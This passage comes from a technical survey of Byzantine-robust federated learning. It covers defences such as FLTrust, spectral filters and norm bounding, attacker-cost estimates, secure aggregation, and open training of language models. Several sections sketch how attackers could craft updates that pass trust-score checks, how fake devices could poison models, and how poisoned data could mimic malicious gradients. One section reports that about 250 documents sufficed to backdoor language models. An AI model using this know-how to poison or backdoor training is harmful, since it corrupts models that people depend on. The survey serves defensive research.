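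One step of the proof also looks wrong. RandEigen removes vectors with a probability proportional to their unsquared distance from the mean. These distances add up to the same total on both sides of the mean, so if all the attackers are on one side, each round removes on average at least as many honest vectors as hostile ones. The proof sketch states the opposite. In the diagonal example, the server would lose about 20 honest workers along with the 20 hostile ones, but the attack would still be stopped.

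### Spectral defences and attackers who know the subspace

Heterogeneous data is harder for these methods to handle, as it was for DnC. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) estimates the usual directions of training from about 50 past updates. The server runs Krum on the part of each new vector that lies in those directions, and rejects vectors whose remaining part is too large.

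Tests of SpectralKrum used CIFAR-10 with very uneven data and included two attacks designed for such defences. One places hostile vectors inside the directions the server has recorded, and the other gradually shifts that record. SpectralKrum was competitive with other rules against both, but it had no consistent advantage against wrong labels or the min-max attack. Its result against the first attack is somewhat surprising, because a hostile vector that lies entirely in the recorded directions has no component outside them and so always passes the final check. Honest vectors may fail that check, because the server sets the limit from past aggregates, which contain less noise than one worker's update.

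*Spectral Sentinel* (Mishra, 2025) compares the variances in all directions with the pattern that independent noise would produce. The method averaged 78.4% accuracy over 12 attack types, against 63.4% for the best alternative. Mishra also claims that no method can detect attackers from gradients alone once σ²f² reaches 0.25. This cannot be a general limit, because multiplying the loss by ten would multiply σ² by 100 without making the attackers any harder to find.

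In *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, Zhao and Wan (2023) filter the workers' vectors until only a few directions of high variance remain, then use a small set of clean data for those directions. This can work even if most workers are hostile, provided the attackers don't know the clean data. Attackers who knew it could mirror half of the honest vectors around its mean, leaving two clusters that the server could not tell apart.

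### An argument that large models cannot be secure

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argue that no estimator can make large models both highly accurate and secure. They start from four premises:

- Large models need more text than anyone can check. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, while a billion people writing 300 words a day produce 10¹⁵ in a decade. Many accounts are also fake, and Facebook removed 6 billion of them in 2019 alone.
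- The most accurate models are very large and memorise their training data. (The paper suggests that human-level conversation might need 10¹³ parameters, but much smaller models now converse fluently.)
- Users disagree. They would complete "the greatest of all time tennis player is" with different names, however much text each of them supplied.
- Secure training is at least as hard as secure estimation of a mean. If user i has the loss ‖θ − xᵢ‖², the best θ is the mean of the users' vectors xᵢ.

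The theorem then uses a two-world argument like the one for heterogeneous workers. In this case, f of the n users send a vector of the maximum allowed length Δ, and the rest send its negative. The server receives the same vectors whether the f users are honest or hostile, so any estimate is wrong by at least fΔ/(n − f) in one of the two cases.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues take Δ to be about √d, which makes the squared error about a million when one user in 1,000 is malicious and the model has 10¹² parameters.

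An error of length 1,000 is small relative to vectors of length 1,000,000. The relative error is 0.1%, or about 0.001 per parameter if typical entries are around 1. It would be 0.1% for a model of any size, because f/(n − f) does not depend on d, the number of parameters. The proof uses only one direction, and d enters only through the assumption that Δ grows like √d.

The result therefore depends on how much honest users disagree along a single direction. If their differences were spread evenly over all 10¹² directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, Zhu and colleagues' lower bound would give an error of order 32 for a billion users, almost all of it from sampling. Real disagreements are probably somewhere in between, since differences in language or politics could affect many parameters together. According to the paper, heterogeneity is the bottleneck, and training can be secure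 if most users are honest, draw their data from the same distribution and supply enough of it.

The argument is weaker when it moves from means to language models. With a quadratic loss, training can be as hard as estimating a mean, but other training problems may be easier. The error floor disappears if one model can fit every honest user's data, and by the second premise large models nearly can. Such a model can infer from context that one writer prefers Federer and another prefers Williams. But it can also fit the attackers' text and may repeat it in response to some questions. A small average error would not make that model safe, so the error in the theorem does not measure the disinformation that the paper warns about.

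People who attack a centrally trained model also supply text rather than gradients. The paper cites a proof that malicious data can do as much damage as malicious gradients, but the proof covers linear and logistic regression under convexity assumptions that neural networks do not satisfy.

The argument is strongest where users genuinely disagree and nobody can verify who they are, because more computing power does not help there. The attackers' overall share of users may also understate their influence, because 0.1% of users could write most of the text on an obscure subject. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that genuine users also write hate speech and misinformation, so even a perfect estimate of the honest mean could produce a model that nobody should deploy.

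## 2021 to 2026: Trusted data, real deployments and open training of language models

The two-world arguments do not apply to a server that has its own trusted data, as in the second version of DRAG. Cao, Fang and colleagues had already designed an aggregation rule in *FLTrust* (2020) that needs only about 100 trusted examples.

### Scoring updates against trusted data

The operator collects and labels the examples, which form the root data set. In each round the server computes its own update $g_0$ from them and does the following:

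1. It gives each worker's update $g_i$ a trust score $s_i$, the cosine similarity between $g_i$ and $g_0$. Negative scores become zero.
2. It rescales every update to the length of $g_0$.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

$$F = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \, \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\, g_i , \qquad s_i = \max\big(0, \cos(g_i, g_0)\big) .$$

Suppose the server's own update is (1, 0). Two honest workers send (0.8, 0.6) and (1.2, −1.6), which score 0.8 and 0.6. One hostile worker sends (−10, 0), which scores 0. Another sends (10, 100), which scores about 0.1, and the server shortens it from a length of about 100 to 1. The output is (0.67, 0.07), compared with (0.71, 0) without the hostile workers. The procedure does not use f or require an honest majority.

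Cao and colleagues tested the rule with 20% of the workers hostile. The table gives error rates on unevenly distributed data. "Worst attack" means the most damaging of four: wrong labels, the two attacks of Fang and colleagues, and an attack adapted to FLTrust.

| Rule | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, worst attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
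| Krum | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Median | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

A model trained only on the root data had an error rate of 0.21 on MNIST, so most of what FLTrust's model learned still came from the workers. Under the adapted attack, FLTrust withstood 40% to 60% hostile workers, depending on the data set.

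The adapted attack was probably far from the best possible one. It tried only 100 random directions for each hostile worker, which explores very little of the space in a network with more than 100,000 parameters. A calculation suggests a better attack. If the noise in every update, including the server's, is three times as long as the true gradient, honest updates score only about 0.1. An attacker who knows the server's update, as Cao and colleagues assumed, can combine the server's noise and the reversed true gradient in equal parts. That vector scores about 0.45, and if more than about 9% of the workers send it, the model moves the wrong way. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

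Their theorem covers any number of hostile workers, but it offers little protection. Under its bound, the output can differ from the true gradient by up to three times the error of the server's own update plus twice the length of the true gradient, and the second term alone is large enough to reverse the gradient.

### Unrepresentative trusted data

The root data must also resemble the workers' data. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a growing share of the 100 examples from a single class. Each cell gives the error rate without an attack and then under the adapted attack:

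| Share from one class | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (representative) | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.18 / 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.21 / 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.11 / 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |

A moderate bias does little harm. But with a 60% bias on Fashion-MNIST, the error rate is 0.15 without an attack and 0.90 with one, so an operator who tested the system only without attacks would not notice the weakness.

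Mouri and colleagues object that a trusted data set violates the principle that a federated server holds no client data. The objection seems too strict, because the data need not come from clients. Google created such a set by asking its employees to type on Gboard, its keyboard app. A substitute for patient data from ten hospitals is harder to find. An insider could also poison the trusted data.

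In *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the server forwards every update to an outside auditor, a second organisation that holds the root data and returns trust scores. The auditor compares only the 30% of coordinates that are largest or most unusual in size, because similarity is harder to judge in very high dimensions. Honest workers also modify their local training to make their updates more alike.

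When half the workers flipped the signs of half their parameters, accuracy on evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data fell from 85.8% to 73.9%. When 70% of workers were hostile, accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 19.7% for plain averaging of the same updates. The method also beat FLTrust, although part of its lead comes from better local training.

The tests did not include an attack designed for the auditor, and the design appears vulnerable to one. The auditor scores only a selected part of each update, but the server adds the whole update to the model. An attacker could slightly enlarge the honest values in 30% of the coordinates and reverse the sign of the rest. If all the honest values had the same magnitude, this update would score about 0.55 while pointing against the gradient overall.

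Zhang and colleagues also adapt the FLTrust theorem, and their bound does not show convergence. With learning rate a, it multiplies the remaining error in each round by at least

$$\sqrt{1 - a\mu + a^2L^2} + 2aL .$$

μ is the smallest curvature of the loss and L is the largest. Since μ cannot exceed L, this factor is above 1 for every positive learning rate, so the bound grows each round.

The arrangement moves the trust problem to another organisation, the auditor. Zhang and colleagues assume that the law and its reputation keep the auditor honest. They also assume its data resemble the workers' data, although in one of their uneven splits 79% of the auditor's 382 examples came from a single class.

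### How many phones could an attacker control?

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) questioned whether production systems need elaborate defences. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. They estimated that a realistic attacker could alter the updates of at most 0.01% of phones, or the training data of at most 0.1%.

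Their argument is mainly about cost. At $25 per phone, compromising 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and 25% would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker must also break into each phone's software, avoid malware detection and keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that many compromised phones could use them for bank fraud instead. An insider might compromise a larger share, but would probably control the server too, and no aggregation rule can protect against that. The percentages come from surveys and discussions with experts, and nobody has measured them.

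The experiments spread the data over 1,000 to 34,000 simulated phones and selected 25 to 50 for each round. With plain averaging, accuracy in per cent was:

| Data set | No attack | 0.1% poison their data | 0.01% send hostile updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

(The paper's detailed results for FEMNIST differ, with a loss of about five points from poisoned data and two from hostile updates.)

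With Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or norm bounding, the loss was at most one point at these shares. In most settings it was below one point even when 1% of the phones were hostile. Norm bounding shortens every update that exceeds a fixed length, then averages all the updates. It takes about nd operations, compared with n²d for Krum, which matters when a server receives 5,000 updates in a round. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that such simple defences are enough for production systems with many devices.

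The table makes averaging look more robust than it is, because each figure is the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. The attackers could multiply their updates by a factor such as 10²⁰, so the first attacker the server selected would destroy the model, and the table would still show its best accuracy from before that round. An operator who had saved earlier versions could restore one, but training under attack would still have failed.

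Averaging also benefited from the small number of phones per round. If 0.01% of phones are hostile and the server selects 50 per round, about 0.5% of rounds include at least one hostile phone, compared with about 39% if it selects 5,000.

The evidence for norm bounding is better, because a hostile phone's update cannot exceed the permitted length, however often the server selects that phone. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% hostile phones, accuracy fell by less than five points with norm bounding and did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. But Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves argue that a loss of a few points matters commercially and is hard to detect, and they did not study backdoor attacks.

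They argue that contracts and professional maintenance make hostile updates unlikely in groups of organisations. This is plausible for banks and hospitals, but the experiments do not test it. The low percentages also do not apply to such groups, since one dishonest member in a group of ten is 10% of the workers.

Mouri and colleagues agree that coordinating thousands of phones is impractical, but their attack, XFED, does not require coordination. They suggest that malicious apps or compromised software updates could spread the malware, citing Triada and Joker, which spread through Android phones. An attacker would still have to infect the phones, however, and they do not estimate what share such malware could reach.

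### False identities

The estimate of 0.01% counts genuine phones and assumes that the operator already keeps out fake ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a company facing millions of fake accounts should improve its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. That is sensible, but it makes the security of the aggregation rule depend on those checks.

*MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) assumes that an attacker cannot compromise a large share of genuine phones but can register fake ones, which have no data. The attacker chooses a model with low accuracy, and the fake phones send enlarged updates that pull the global model towards it. The attack significantly lowered the global model's accuracy even when the server used classical robust rules and norm clipping.

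Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, point out that one laptop can simulate many Android phones. In their attack, PoisonedFL, the attackers randomly choose at the start which parameters to raise and which to lower, then push the model in that direction every round. They compare successive global models to see whether the push is working. If it is not, they assume that the server has been filtering their updates and send smaller ones.

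The attack works without access to honest updates or knowledge of the aggregation rule. It broke eight defences, in many cases reducing the model to random guessing. It probably succeeds largely because it keeps pushing the model in a fixed direction. In a test on MNIST with the trimmed mean, a different attack, by Fang and colleagues, did serious damage in the first 1,000 rounds, when only about 10% of the signs in its malicious updates flipped from one round to the next. Later, more than 40% flipped, so the updates cancelled each other out and the model recovered.

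A server could look for workers whose signs never change, but the attackers can respond by flipping a small random portion of their signs each round.

To control 20% of all participants, an attacker needs 2,500 fake phones if there are 10,000 genuine ones, but 250 million if there are a billion. Small open systems are therefore much more exposed than Gboard.

Identity checks make it harder for one operator to control many workers. For example, Google's Play Integrity service, which replaced SafetyNet on Android, helps apps recognise tampered or simulated devices, and a group of hospitals can admit members by contract. However, an admitted worker can still send dishonest updates, and malware on a genuine phone may pass the checks.

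### Choosing f

Even an accurate estimate of the hostile share is not enough to choose f, because the server samples its workers and the number of hostile ones varies from round to round. If 20% of all phones are hostile and the server selects 50, a round will contain ten hostile phones on average. With f = 15, about 3% of rounds will still contain more than 15, so the guarantee for a single round would not hold in about 30 of 1,000 rounds. The operator can raise f, but then the rule discards more honest updates and its error bound grows.

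Accidental faults require a different estimate. Suppose each of 25 workers has a 5% chance of failing in a given round. If the failures are independent, the chance that 13 or more fail together is less than one in ten billion. But workers often run the same software. If one update in 1,000 contains a bug that reverses gradients, each update has a one in 1,000 chance of making all 25 fail together. Mouri and colleagues list firmware flaws and misconfigured update channels among the ways attackers could also reach many workers at once.

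The Byzantine model allows faults to be correlated, so it would be a mistake to choose f by multiplying workers' failure probabilities as if they were independent. Running different software on different workers reduces the risk of correlated faults, but a voting rule offers no protection when most workers share the same error.

### Updates that the server cannot see

Federated learning keeps data on the workers, but the updates they send can reveal that data. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) describes attacks that reconstruct training examples from gradients. Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update.

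In a simple version, every pair of workers agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose three workers have the values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2. Workers 1 and 2 share the number 5, workers 1 and 3 share −3, and workers 2 and 3 share 7. They send

- 0.9 + 5 − 3 = 2.9
- 1.0 − 5 + 7 = 3.0
- 1.2 + 3 − 7 = −2.8

The masks cancel in the sum, which is still 3.1. But the server can no longer use a robust rule. The median of the masked values, 2.9, is meaningless, and so are the distances that Krum needs. Norm bounding also fails, because the server cannot measure the norm of each update. Workers could shorten their own updates before masking them, but a hostile worker would not, so the server would need cryptographic proof that every worker had done so.

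One compromise is to use secure aggregation within small groups and then apply a robust rule to the group averages. But with 100 workers in ten groups of ten, five hostile workers in five different groups can corrupt half the averages. Smaller groups tolerate more hostile workers but hide each update less well. An outside auditor makes the conflict between privacy and robustness worse, because a second organisation then sees every update.

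*EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) addresses a different danger, a server that returns a false sum. The workers derive a random vector from the server's intermediate result, and each calculates the inner product of that vector with its own model. These products must add up to the vector's inner product with the combined model. If the server altered the sum, the check almost certainly fails. But it does not detect a worker that submits a harmful model and reports the matching product, because the server's sum is still correct. Liao and colleagues assume that workers follow the protocol and leave hostile workers as a separate problem.

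False identities also threaten privacy. Gilbert observes that a dishonest server could invent all the other participants in a round, subtract their known values from the sum and recover the one genuine update. He proposes instead that each worker add noise, in an amount that depends on how many workers take part. Most of the noise cancels in the average, but it also increases the variance among honest updates, which makes it harder for a robust rule to distinguish them from malicious ones.

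### Open training of language models

Since 2025, some groups have trained language models on machines that belong to strangers. Prime Intellect, a company that builds software for distributed training, used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2 (2025), a model with 32 billion parameters. In this method, the model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Outside contributors ran the model to write answers, while trusted machines computed the gradients, which largely avoided the problem of aggregating gradients from untrusted machines.

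A contributor could still cheat by using a smaller model or inventing answers. Each answer therefore comes with a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. A checker runs the finished answer through the model and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences between graphics chips. This takes far less time than writing the answer, because the model can process all the words of a finished text at once. The check is a form of recomputation, which required too much computation to use on ordinary gradients in 2017.

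Templar, a project that pays contributors in cryptocurrency, accepts updates from strangers. Its scoring system, Gauntlet, first checks that a contributor is online and synchronized with the others. Validators then apply individual updates to the model and measure how much the loss falls. A rating tracks each contributor's results over time and helps determine their payment and whether their updates enter the model. Templar used Gauntlet for a 1.2-billion-parameter model in 2025 and for the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B in 2026.

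Gauntlet resembles the validation check that Fang and colleagues proposed, but it also pays contributors. Payment attracts honest contributors but also people who try to get paid without doing the work, for instance by copying someone else's update under a second name. Gauntlet therefore gives contributors different data and checks whether an update improves the model more on its sender's data than on other data. Even with payment, a test based on loss can miss a backdoor, because a backdoor can leave the loss on ordinary text almost unchanged.

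Both projects use validators that can see the training text and test or recompute what they receive, and neither relies mainly on a rule such as Krum or the median. The server in the Byzantine model lacks the information needed for these checks, and a group of hospitals could not use them without sharing its patients' data.

### Gradient attacks through data

If the contributors supply text and the developer computes every gradient, the attackers seem to lose most of their freedom. For some models they lose none of it. Take linear regression, where an example consists of an input vector x and a target y, and the loss is ½(⟨θ, x⟩ − y)². The gradient is

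$$\big(\langle\theta, x\rangle - y\big)\,x .$$

An attacker who knows θ and wants the gradient to equal some vector u chooses x = u and y = ⟨θ, u⟩ − 1. The bracket is then 1, so the gradient is u. In the five-worker example, the parameter was 3 and the hostile worker sent −9.2. It could have sent the same value by following the protocol on one false example, x = −9.2 and y = −28.6.

Farhadkhani and colleagues showed in 2022 that data poisoning can match gradient attacks for linear and logistic regression under certain conditions. Neural networks place more limits on the gradients that poisoned data can produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function max(x, y), whose slope in either variable is always 0 or 1, so no data can produce a slope of 50. The poisoned inputs may also have to be valid images or text.

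Bouaziz and colleagues tested how much this restriction protects neural networks in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. They chose a malicious gradient and searched for inputs that would produce a gradient close to it. In a worst-case setting, poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced a network to guessing, so the attacker does not need an exact match. However, the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the model during training, which someone who posts text on the internet months earlier does not have.

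Bareilles and colleagues argue that this link makes robust aggregation relevant even when a single machine does all the training. They also cite evidence from 2025 experiments by Souly, Rando and colleagues that attackers can poison language models with a nearly constant number of samples, regardless of model size. About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Theorems about aggregation usually assume a limit on the hostile share, f/n, whereas this attack kept working even as the share of poisoned text fell in larger training sets.
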